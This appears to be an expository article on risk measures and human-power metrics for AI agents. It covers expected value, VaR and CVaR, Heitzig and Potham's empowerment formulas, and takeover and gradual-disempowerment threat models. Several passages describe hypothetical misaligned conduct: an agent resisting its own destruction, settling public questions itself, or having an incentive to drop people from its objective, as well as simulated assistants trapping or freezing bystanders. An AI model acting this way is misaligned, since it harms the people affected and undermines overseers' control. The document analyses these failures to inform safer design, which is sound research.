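# Risk measures in the objectives of AI agents facing uncertainty about long-run human power

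## Background: agents, human power and gambles with it

A risk measure is a rule that turns a range of possible outcomes, each with its probability, into a single number, so that a decision-maker can rank actions whose results are uncertain. Banks and insurers use risk measures to judge how much money they might lose. Risk measures have a newer use in AI safety, where some researchers propose AI systems whose goal is to preserve or increase human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Such a system will seldom know exactly how its actions will affect that power. An action may very probably give people more choices but carry a small chance of permanently leaving them with almost none. Designers use the risk measure to specify how much of that risk the system should accept in exchange for a probable gain.

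### Agents, objectives and world models

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use the term "agentic" for AI systems that are able and permitted to undertake complex actions with little supervision. An agent's policy is the rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Its objective is the quantity that the policy should make large. The agent predicts the results of its actions with a world model, a probabilistic account of which states follow from which actions. "World model" is a loose term, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators.

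*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows how the parts of such an agent fit together when the objective is human power. The world model lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent and to the people around it, and the probability of each transition between states. A separate model describes how people would behave given any goal they might have. The agent never tries to find out which goals they actually have. It uses the two models to compute how well people could attain each possible goal, then combines the results into one figure for long-term human power. The policy chooses higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximization and use it because the model may be wrong or the metric may miss something that matters, so some actions will only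 seem empowering.

Many agents have no separate world model component but may still contain a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. However, these theorems guarantee only an approximate model, which can be accurate overall but inaccurate about an event that happens one time in a hundred.

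### Sudden and gradual disempowerment

Disempowerment is a large and lasting loss of human power. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity has lost its influence over where civilization goes. An objective that counts attainable goals captures incapacitation most directly. It can miss a kind of domination that worries some philosophers, in which an AI system could control people but does not. Heitzig and Potham's metric depends on what the agent will do, so power that the agent never uses does not lower the metric.

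Most of the older literature on AI risk describes a sudden loss of human power through an AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. The usual argument is that money, computing power and political influence help with nearly any goal, so a capable system with almost any goal has some reason to acquire them. Bales takes this argument seriously but considers it far from decisive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to disempowerment in which no AI system seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these institutions cannot run without human work and cooperation. Labor still earns about 60% of US national income. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge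 lose to firms that do not. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens, much as governments funded by oil revenue do now. People might stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the mechanisms in two versions of the gradual hypothesis, including this one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a milder loss, which it calls situational disempowerment, in real conversations with AI assistants. One example is a user coming away with a distorted picture of reality. The paper contrasts this with the more permanent, structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

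The choice of a risk measure depends more on whether human disempowerment is permanent than on how quickly it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to machines does not meet the second condition as long as people can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement.

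People might become unable to recover power because the tools for recovering it are themselves forms of power. A strike works only against an employer who needs workers. The risk that soldiers may refuse an order restrains a government, but automated forces remove that restraint. Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing a problem in one area can cause harm in another. For example, if the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

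A firm's owners may reasonably look at its average results, because money lost one year can be earned back the next. This reasoning fails for people who have lost the means of influence, because they have nothing left with which to regain it and so also lose the good years that would have followed.

### Expected value and a gamble with human power

Heitzig and Potham measure power in bits. A person who can choose any one of k goals and be sure of reaching it has log2 k bits of power, so each extra bit doubles the number of options. With this unit, a choice between two actions, "keep" and "gamble", can serve as a test case for any objective.

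| Action | Probability | Human power | Equivalent number of sure options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100% | 10 bits | 1,024 |
| Gamble | 99% | 12 bits | 4,096 |
| Gamble | 1% | 0 bits | 1 |

Zero bits means one option, which is no choice at all: the same thing happens whatever people do. Take that outcome to be permanent.

The expected value of an action is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the gamble, this is 0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × 0 = 11.88 bits. Keeping gives 10 bits. An agent that maximizes expected human power therefore gambles, even with a correct world model and an objective that is entirely about people. The 1% chance of disempowerment lowers the gamble's expected value by 0.12 bits, while a successful gamble yields 2 bits more than keeping.

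The decision is not close, because the same agent would accept the gamble at any chance of disempowerment below one in six. If the prize were 20 bits instead of 12, it would accept any chance below one in two. If prizes have no upper limit, then for every probability of disempowerment below 100%, some prize is large enough to outweigh it. The logarithm in the unit already adds some caution, but only a little. An agent that maximized the expected number of options instead of bits would take the original gamble at any chance of disempowerment below about 75%.

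Economists have studied the same problem for a whole society. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a social planner who decides whether transformative AI is worth a risk of human extinction. A planner with low risk aversion tolerates a far higher risk than a more cautious one if the benefits of consumption have no upper limit. The tolerable risk also rises with the growth rate expected from AI.

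Expected value does not reflect the spread of the outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with bets on a fair coin. One pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails, and another pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so an agent that considers only expected value is indifferent between them.

Even so, there are serious arguments for the rule. Decision theorists have derived expected utility maximization from axioms of rational choice, and some argue that whoever follows it does better in the long run. The long-run argument has little force here because it needs wins and losses to average out over many bets, and a permanent loss ends the series. The axioms are harder to dismiss, but they concern utility, a measure of how good an outcome is, and they do not require it to rise linearly with bits. An agent can obey them and still value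 the step from 0 bits to 1 far more than the step from 11 to 12.

People often break the axioms in a case much like the gamble above. The economist Maurice Allais offered a choice between a certain $1 million and a bet with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. Most of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, and no consistent set of utilities for money produces both choices. Whether an AI agent that acts on behalf of everyone should choose the same way is a separate question.

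We can compare a cautious objective with a bold one by finding each one's certainty equivalent for a given gamble, which is the sure outcome that the objective ranks equal to the gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of a slightly risk-averse agent that is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,001. The gamble pays $1,000.50 on average, so the agent gives up about 50 cents on average to avoid the uncertainty.

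For an agent that maximizes expected human power, the certainty equivalent of the gamble is its expected value, 11.88 bits. A more cautious objective gives a lower figure, and if that figure is below 10 bits, keeping ranks above the gamble. Risk measures differ widely, and one common measure gives no weight to the 1% chance and puts the gamble at the full 12 bits.

Heitzig and Potham lay down axioms for how an objective should treat uncertainty and find that three kinds of formula satisfy them: plain expected value, a formula that favors risk and one that penalizes it. Consistency alone therefore does not determine which attitude to risk designers should choose. Heitzig and Potham adopt the penalty because they want the agent to reduce uncertainty about human power, and they acknowledge that this is a value judgment.

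### Caution about what?

Risk aversion always concerns a particular quantity, and proposals for "risk-averse AI" involve at least three different ones. The one discussed so far is human power. An agent that is risk-averse about human power rates an action lower if its effects on people are uncertain or include a very bad case.

Forethought instead proposes an agent that is risk-averse about its own resources, such as money and computing power. It would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is for a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, to accept a modest, reliable payment rather than attempt a rebellion that might fail. This could protect people, but only indirectly. If the gamble with human power left the agent's own resources the same in every case, caution about resources would give it no reason to turn the gamble down.

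The remaining kind of caution concerns which of the agent's models is true. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that assigns a degree of belief to each of many world models. It collects the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward under every model in that set, which is a plain average over the outcomes that model predicts. It judges each policy by the lowest of these averages and follows the policy whose lowest average is highest.

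Such an agent can gamble even if it is very pessimistic. Suppose its reward is human power in bits and it has three plausible models, in which the chance of disempowerment is 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Under the worst model, the gamble's expected value is 11.64 bits, well above 10. The agent would decline the gamble only if one of its models put the chance above one in six.

Caution about human power has the opposite gap, because it has no effect on how an agent values the gamble if the agent's only model rules out the disaster. Even an extremely cautious agent with such a model would value the gamble as a certain 12 bits.

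Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, conclude that a system needs protection both from severe losses due to chance and from uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. For each new case, their method forms a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the training data, and the set is larger where similar data are scarce. It then picks the prediction that limits severe losses under the worst distribution in the set. In their experiments, this avoided catastrophic decisions and reduced average performance only slightly, but the tasks were classification and reinforcement learning problems, which are very different from decisions about long-run human power. Work on world models more often addresses chance and model uncertainty separately. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a common approach trains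 the policy for the best expected return under the model, which averages over chance. Pessimistic methods such as RAMBO-RL instead train the policy against an adversary that picks the least favorable model from a plausible range.

### Declining the gamble, and what comes after

Whether a risk measure discourages gambles with human power depends on two questions. The first is the arithmetic question of whether the measure puts the gamble's certainty equivalent below 10 bits, and whether it still does so when the probabilities are slightly wrong or the agent faces the choice repeatedly. The second is what the agent does if it doesn't take the gamble.

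In the example, the only alternative is to keep, which is defined to be harmless. A real agent has many more options, such as waiting, gathering information or asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands the decision to a human mentor when the mentor's way of acting looks sufficiently better than the agent's own worst-case prospects. But people who can switch an agent off are also a source of uncertainty, and if the agent's help adds to their power, it counts a shutdown as a loss. Heitzig and Potham expect that their agent would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because destruction would end its help permanently.

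## Measuring human power in numbers

In the choice between keeping and gambling, 10 bits stood for a sure choice among 1,024 goals. Real choices are seldom sure and usually affect many people, so an agent needs a rule that converts a whole situation into bits. Heitzig and Potham first score how well one person could attain one goal (C), then combine those scores over all the goals the person might have (I), and finally combine the results over everyone (P). They build aversion to risk and inequality into these steps, so it applies before the agent compares any gambles.

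### How well a person can attain a goal

A goal, in this metric, is a set of states of the world that would give a person what they want. C is the probability that the person will attain the goal if they pursue it, reduced for delay. It equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the modeled future has ended without it. In every other case,

C = γ × (the average of C one step later),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a person who has an 80% chance of attaining a goal after exactly ten steps has a C of 0.99^10 × 0.8, or about 0.72.

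To take the average, the agent assumes that the person pursues the goal with ordinary human mistakes and that the agent follows its own policy. For everyone else, it averages over all the goals they might have. C does not depend on who brings the goal about, so someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow has a C close to 1.

Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms for C. It may depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. It is zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and it stays below 1 until the goal holds, because a goal can become irrelevant while the person waits. C otherwise depends only on the distribution of its value one step later, and it rises continuously as that distribution improves. The last axiom, independence, says that if two situations share a possible next state with the same probability, that state has no effect on which situation has the higher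 C.

These axioms narrow C down to a family of formulas. Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest and call this a pragmatic choice. This formula makes C risk-neutral, so a 50% chance of attaining a goal counts half as much as certainty (before discounting). Other formulas in the family would have made C itself somewhat risk-averse.

### From goals to bits

A person's individual power combines the scores for all their possible goals:

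I = log2 Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over the goals, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. If a person can attain any one of k goals for sure, each C is 1 and I is log2 k, as before.

Seven axioms lead to this formula. Four of them make I a sum of separate contributions: all goals count alike, power rises with every C, goals with equal C in two situations don't affect the comparison, and unreachable goals add nothing. The fifth, which Heitzig and Potham call reliability preference, requires power to rise when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the contributions must grow faster than C does. The sixth requires that delaying all goals equally not change any ranking, and only a power of C satisfies it. The seventh requires power to add up across independent parts of life, which gives the logarithm. For example, a person with 3 bits of choice at work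 and 2 bits at home, where neither affects the other, has 5 bits in total.

Under the axiom that all goals count alike, the agent does not have to judge which goals matter, but the result depends on how the designer lists the goals. A thousand trivial variants of one goal add nearly 10 bits if a person can attain each of them, while an important goal with only one version adds very little. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list could be badly specified or manipulated. They suggest treating every state in the world model as a goal instead, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

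### Why a fixed outcome scores above a random one

The exponent ζ introduces the first aversion to risk. If a person can choose between two sure outcomes, the sum is 2 and the person has 1 bit. Suppose instead that the person chooses between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in all, each attainable with probability 1/2. With ζ = 1, the sum would again be 2, so the person would still have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the person has 0 bits.

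The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by considering people who have no influence. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, one goal has a C of 1 and the others have 0, so I is 0 bits for any ζ. If chance picks one of k outcomes instead, every C is 1/k and I is (1 − ζ) log2 k. With ζ = 2 this is −log2 k, the negative of the score for someone who can choose freely among all k. Heitzig and Potham find this symmetry natural, with an all-powerful person at one end, all-powerful "nature" at the other, and zero when neither decides anything.

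The metric therefore ranks a fixed outcome above a lottery, although the person controls neither. For k = 1,024 and ζ = 2, replacing the lottery with a fixed outcome raises the person's measured power by 10 bits, as much as going from one option to 1,024. With ζ = 1.1, the same replacement would raise it by only 1 bit.

These figures come from a simplified case in which no goal holds at the start. The full metric requires every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps I from falling below 0. If we add one goal that already holds and ignore discounting, the fixed outcome scores 1 bit and the lottery about 0.001 bits. The gap is much smaller, but the order is the same.

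Other people's choices also count as chance, because the agent averages over their possible goals. Oddly, this means the formula can score a decision imposed by the agent higher than a majority vote. Suppose five people vote between two options, and each regards the other four as equally likely to vote either way. A voter's preferred option wins with probability 11/16. With ζ = 2 and no goal that already holds, the sum is 2 × (11/16)^2 = 0.95, which gives each voter −0.08 bits. If the agent imposes one of the options, everyone has 0 bits. With three voters, the vote scores higher, at 0.17 bits each. But for any ζ above 1, the imposed decision scores higher once the electorate is large enough, because one voter's chance of getting the preferred option approaches one half.

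This calculation, which applies the formula to a single isolated decision, suggests that an agent with this objective could favor settling public questions itself, which looks much like the disenfranchisement Bales describes. Heitzig and Potham mention a variant that might help, in which the metric also counts what groups can attain together. Five voters acting together can secure either option, so the group would have 1 bit before the agent intervened and none afterward.

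### Empowerment as channel capacity

Most earlier work measured power without reference to goals. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure from information theory that treats the link between an agent's actions and their results as a communication channel. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, the largest amount of information that the choice of actions can carry about the states that follow. Without noise, it reduces to the logarithm of the number of different states the actions can produce, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes. A person who can bring about k outcomes with certainty then has log2 k bits on either measure.

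The measures differ when chance or human error is involved. A choice between two coin tosses has a channel capacity of 1 bit, because an observer who sees the result can tell which coin the person chose. Heitzig and Potham's metric gives 0 bits with ζ = 2. A fixed outcome and a random one that nobody influences both have zero capacity, so channel capacity gives an agent no reason to replace chance with a fixed outcome. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a perfectly rational person making a single choice, I is at least the channel capacity minus a noise penalty that grows with ζ.

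Channel capacity also does not account for whether people can use their options. Computing it involves searching for the mix of actions that would carry the most information. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that this search only serves to score a state and does not predict what the person will do. Adding options can never lower the capacity, because the search can leave some of them out.

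In Heitzig and Potham's metric, too many options can reduce power. They model a person who usually picks the wanted option but makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. A parameter β describes how reliable the person is. Power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. The person then gets the wanted option 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 1,000 options, the success rate falls to 2% and power to −1.4 bits, whereas the channel capacity would be almost 10 bits.

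Information-based measures nevertheless have some practical advantages. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to increase the influence of a person's actions on future states. They could estimate this influence from experience, without a model of the person's goals. The method outperformed earlier ones in a grid world with obstacles and also worked in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. The proof covers one person and one assistant, and it assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable.

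### When helping one person costs another

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examines how an AI assistant that serves only one person affects others nearby. It introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with an assistant and two simulated people, the user it serves and a bystander. Both people try to reach goal squares. They do not compete for reward, but walls and movable boxes can block their way.

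The main experiment used 400 randomly generated layouts on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The first kind stood on the grid and could only push the boxes next to it, and the second could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time, and the fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps.

Yang and colleagues trained each kind of assistant with each of two objectives: maximizing the user's empowerment, or inferring the user's goal and helping the user reach it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one acting at random. They estimated empowerment over a three-step horizon.

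| Assistant's abilities | Bystander disempowered: maximizing user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. Some pushed a box toward the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Others arranged boxes into a narrow passage and waited in it. An assistant without a body left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. The assistants that could freeze people often did so when the bystander moved near the user.

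For assistants with a body, the difference between the two objectives was small enough to be due to chance, but for those without one, maximizing empowerment did much less damage than pursuing an inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gap in the last row arises because an assistant that estimates empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, while one that pursues an inferred goal treats those movements as interference and removes them.

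The experiments show that an assistant can disempower people without any incentive to harm them. The percentages do not show how often such harm would occur elsewhere, because the layout generator starts the user in a spot that boxes can enclose and keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's path. The user therefore needs help much more than the bystander does.

One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. On 110 further layouts, Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of these, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less.

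An assistant that maximizes the plain sum of people's power can reduce one person's power if others gain more. Suppose an action raises the user from 3 bits to 5 and lowers the bystander from 2 bits to 1. The total rises from 5 to 6, so the assistant takes the action.

### Combining the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people who have little power. Their formula for present aggregate power is

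P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and the parameter ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. Each person adds a penalty to the sum. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for a person with 0 bits, 1/2 for 1 bit, 1/4 for 2 bits, and so on toward zero. A larger sum means a lower P. In the example of the user and bystander, the penalties rise from 0.375 to 0.53, so P falls from 1.4 to 0.9 and the action ranks below doing nothing.

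The axioms resemble those that economists use for social welfare. Everyone counts alike, P rises with each person's power, and people whose power is the same in two situations do not affect the comparison. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged. Together, these conditions make P depend on a sum of terms, one for each person. As with I, delaying everyone's goals equally must not change a ranking. The exponential form follows if we also require either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, or that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Additivity for a single person then gives the logarithm.

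Under Corollary 4.1 of the paper, taking away one person's last bit of choice, from 1 bit to 0, cannot be offset by raising k others from 1 bit each, however high they go, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one other person when ξ = 1, three when ξ = 2, and seven when ξ = 3. For example, when ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have penalties that sum to 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's penalty alone is 1, and the other's stays above zero however powerful they become, so P must fall.

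This protection fails with more people. With ξ = 1 and two others, the penalties sum to 1.5 at the start. They also sum to 1.5 if one person has 0 bits and the other two have 2 bits each, so any further gain to those two makes the trade worthwhile. Ruling out such trades among 8 billion people who start with 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 33, and P would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

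A low ξ allows very small gains to outweigh one person's loss if enough people receive them. If ξ is 1 and a billion people have 10 bits of power each, raising each person's power by a millionth of a bit outweighs taking the last choice from someone who had 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the aversion to inequality in their axioms may seem extreme. They defend it with the idea that every individual has some minimal rights, but in a large population only a high ξ secures those rights.

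The formula is still far more cautious than an average. Suppose 100 people have 10 bits each, and an action would raise 99 of them to 12 bits and leave one with 0. These are the numbers of the original gamble, with people in place of chances. The average rises to 11.88 bits. With ξ = 1, however, P ranks the result equal to everyone having 6.6 bits, so the action scores far worse than leaving everyone at 10. This caution applies only when it is certain that someone will lose. If all 100 people face the gamble together, they will all have 12 bits or all have 0, so there is no inequality for ξ to penalize. How the agent then weighs the 1% chance depends on a separate uncertainty-aversion parameter, ρ.

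### What changed from the 2025 version

The formulas for individual and aggregate power came before the axioms that now support them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) raised each goal's probability to the power ζ, summed the results and took a logarithm. They presented many of these forms as design choices that made the metric easy to compute or gave the agent good incentives, and called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". They set ζ to 2 and ξ to 1. The 2026 version derives the forms for I and P from axioms and leaves both parameters open.

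The 2025 paper also illustrates what ξ = 1 means for people with many options. If the agent takes one option from someone who has k, where k is large, it can make up for this by giving two more options to another person who has k, or five more to a person who has 2k.

The earlier version assumed that each person plans for the worst action the agent has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham acknowledged that this was unrealistic, but it rewarded the agent for making binding commitments. The 2026 version works with any model of human behavior and shows that commitments can still be worthwhile, because people plan better when they know what the agent will do.

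The 2025 version took a plain average over uncertain futures, without ρ. The quantity it averaged already weighted lost bits exponentially, so it produces the same ranking as the 2026 formula with ρ = 1. The 2026 version makes the degree of caution adjustable.

Only the 2025 paper includes an experiment. A simulated robot shared a small grid world with one person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, without any information about the person's actual goal. The experiment could not test the aversion to inequality because there was only one person on the grid.

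### Who belongs in the sum

Heitzig and Potham define P for a fixed set of people, but real populations change, and an agent's actions can affect who lives and who is born. The next figures are calculated from the formula; Heitzig and Potham do not report them.

Every person adds a positive penalty, so removing anyone from the sum raises P. With ξ = 1, the penalties of four people with 2 bits each sum to 1, so P is 0. Removing one of them raises P to 0.42. The gain is larger if the person who disappears has little power. If three people have 2 bits and the fourth has none, P is −0.81. Helping the fourth person reach 2 bits raises P to 0, but dropping that person from the sum raises it to 0.42, which is more than any amount of help could achieve. If everyone disappears, the sum is zero and P is infinite.

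The cause is the axiom that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, so a missing person gets the same score as one with unlimited power. Replacing the sum with an average would break this axiom without solving the problem, since the average penalty still falls when someone with below-average power disappears.

The list of people must therefore be the same for all the outcomes the agent compares, and people who die must stay on it. Scoring them at 0 bits fits the rest of the metric, because what happens no longer depends on what they want. A death then takes a person from, say, 10 bits to 0 and lowers P, as it should.

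A permanent list creates a different problem, because the dead accumulate and each adds a penalty of 1. With 1,000 dead on the list, raising 1,000 living people from 10 bits to 12 increases P by only about 0.001 bits, compared with 2 bits if the dead were not counted. Under soft maximization, the agent's choices depend on differences in P, so with differences this small it would act almost at random. One remedy is to count each person only up to an age that the agent cannot influence, such as their life expectancy at the start. Heitzig and Potham describe a related variant that first combines each person's power over a lifetime, with weights that could reflect life expectancy.

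It is harder to decide how to count people who are not yet born. If they join the list at birth, every birth lowers P, so the agent has a reason to prevent births. If all possible people are on the list from the start with 0 bits, every birth raises P, so the agent has a reason to cause as many as it can. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind, similar to those in welfare theory, when the metric covers very large populations, and leave them unsolved. Listing only people alive today avoids both incentives but leaves out most of the people whom permanent disempowerment would affect.

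## Quantile measures: value at risk and the average of the worst cases

An agent that can measure every possible outcome in bits still needs a way to compare actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Banks often do this by sorting the possible outcomes from worst to best, taking a small share of the worst, such as 5%, and judging a position by the outcome at the edge of that share or the outcomes inside it. The size of the share is the tail level, α. Most of the financial literature measures losses, but the same formulas work for gains such as human power, where higher is better.

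### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of the tail. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, defines it for gains. If X is the uncertain amount of power, then

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α.

In the choice between keeping and gambling, the gamble leaves people with 0 bits in the worst 1% of cases and 12 bits in the other 99%, so its VaR at 5% is 12 bits. Keeping has a VaR of 10 bits, so an agent that maximizes VaR at 5% gambles. The disaster has no effect on the gamble's VaR, which would still be 12 bits if the chance of disempowerment were 4.9%. At exactly 5%, it would drop to 0.

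Such an agent can gain by moving harm into the part of the distribution that VaR ignores. Suppose it can give people either 12 bits for sure, or 12.1 bits with a 4% chance of 0. It picks the second option, accepting a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment for a tenth of a bit. Lowering α to 1% would prevent this choice, but the agent would still ignore any disaster with a probability below 1%.

Farhi proposes the reverse procedure of fixing a minimum outcome and maximizing the probability of reaching it. A driver who follows this rule takes the route with the best chance of arriving on time, even if another route is faster on average. With a minimum of 5 bits, keeping always succeeds and the gamble succeeds 99% of the time, so the agent keeps. It would also refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of missing the minimum, however large the prize, because keeping is certain to reach it. With a minimum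 of 11 bits, keeping always fails, so the agent gambles.

### Averaging over the tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the whole tail:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_q(X) dq, with q running from 0 to α.

The average of the worst cases is also called expected shortfall or tail VaR. At α = 5%, the gamble's tail is the 1% of cases with 0 bits and another 4% with 12 bits. Its average is (1 × 0 + 4 × 12)/5 = 9.6 bits, which is less than 10, so the agent keeps. A larger α includes more of the good cases, and at α = 6% the two actions tie.

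| Tail level α | VaR of the gamble | CVaR of the gamble | Choice under CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 bits | 0 bits | Keep |
| 2% | 12 bits | 6 bits | Keep |
| 5% | 12 bits | 9.6 bits | Keep |
| 6% | 12 bits | 10 bits | Either |
| 10% | 12 bits | 10.8 bits | Gamble |
| 100% | 12 bits | 11.88 bits | Gamble |

The common description of CVaR as the average of all outcomes no better than VaR is correct for smooth distributions but wrong for this gamble. VaR at 5% is 12 bits, and no outcome of the gamble is better than that, so this method averages all the outcomes and gives 11.88 bits. An agent using it would take the gamble. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers distributions that, like this one, concentrate probability on single values. They are common because many models use a list of scenarios or a finite sample.

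A larger prize can still lead the agent to accept the gamble. If the prize is M bits and the chance p of disempowerment is below α, the gamble's CVaR is M × (1 − p/α). With p = 1% and α = 5%, this is 0.8M, so any prize above 12.5 bits is enough. That is only half a bit more than the original prize, or about 41% more options. The required prize rises to 16.7 bits when p is 2%, 50 bits when p is 4%, and 500 bits when p is 4.9%. When p reaches 5%, the whole tail consists of disasters, so CVaR is 0 and no prize is large enough. CVaR therefore rules out a gamble at every prize only if the probability of disaster is at least α. For rarer disasters, a large enough prize can still outweigh the risk, as it can under expected value.

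### CVaR as an optimization problem

The definition of CVaR requires sorting the outcomes, which is awkward when they depend on a policy that the agent is still choosing. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that avoids this. For gains, their formula is

CVaR_α(X) = the maximum over b of { b − (1/α) × E[max(b − X, 0)] }.

Here b is a target, and the expectation is the average amount by which the outcome falls short of it. For the gamble at α = 5%, a target of 10 bits has an average shortfall of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Multiplying this by 1/α, which is 20, gives a penalty of 2, and subtracting the penalty from the target leaves 8. A target of 12 bits gives 12 − 20 × 0.12 = 9.6. Every outcome falls short of a target of 13 bits, and the total drops to −9.4. The best target, 12 bits, is the VaR, and its total, 9.6, is the average of the worst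 5% of cases, so a single calculation finds both measures.

For any fixed target, the average shortfall is an ordinary expected value, so an agent can use standard planning methods to find the policy that minimizes it, and then adjust the target. Farhi explains that the agent must also keep track of how much of the target remains to be earned.

Changing the penalty for missing the target gives other risk measures. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study the family of measures given by the maximum over b of b + E[u(X − b)], where b is the target and u scores surpluses and shortfalls. CVaR multiplies each shortfall by 1/α and gives no credit for a surplus. An infinite penalty for any shortfall lowers the target to the worst possible outcome.

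In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car-like robot to reach a target without hitting obstacles or crossing hazardous areas, adding a penalty based on the CVaR of the costs of safety violations. The robot reached its goal more often and had fewer collisions than robots trained with risk-neutral methods. However, it could learn from repeated collisions during training, whereas no agent can learn about permanent disempowerment by experiencing it repeatedly.

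### What coherence requires

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have and called a measure coherent if it has all four. They restated the properties for gains in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (2002).

Monotonicity requires an action to rank at least as high as another if it leaves people with at least as much power in every possible case. There seems to be little reason to want an agent that breaks this rule.

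Translation invariance means that adding the same number of bits to every outcome raises the measure by that number. If people had five extra bits in every outcome, the choice would be between 15 bits for sure and a gamble on 17 or 5. At α = 5%, the gamble's CVaR would be 14.6 bits, so the agent would still keep the sure 15 bits. The measure thus treats a fall from 17 bits to 5 like a fall from 12 to 0, although 5 bits still leave people 32 options and 0 bits leave them no choice. A designer who thinks that losing the last options is especially bad may therefore reject translation invariance. However, translation invariance also makes the agent's caution independent of delay, because delaying all goals equally lowers every outcome by the same number of bits in Heitzig and Potham's metric.

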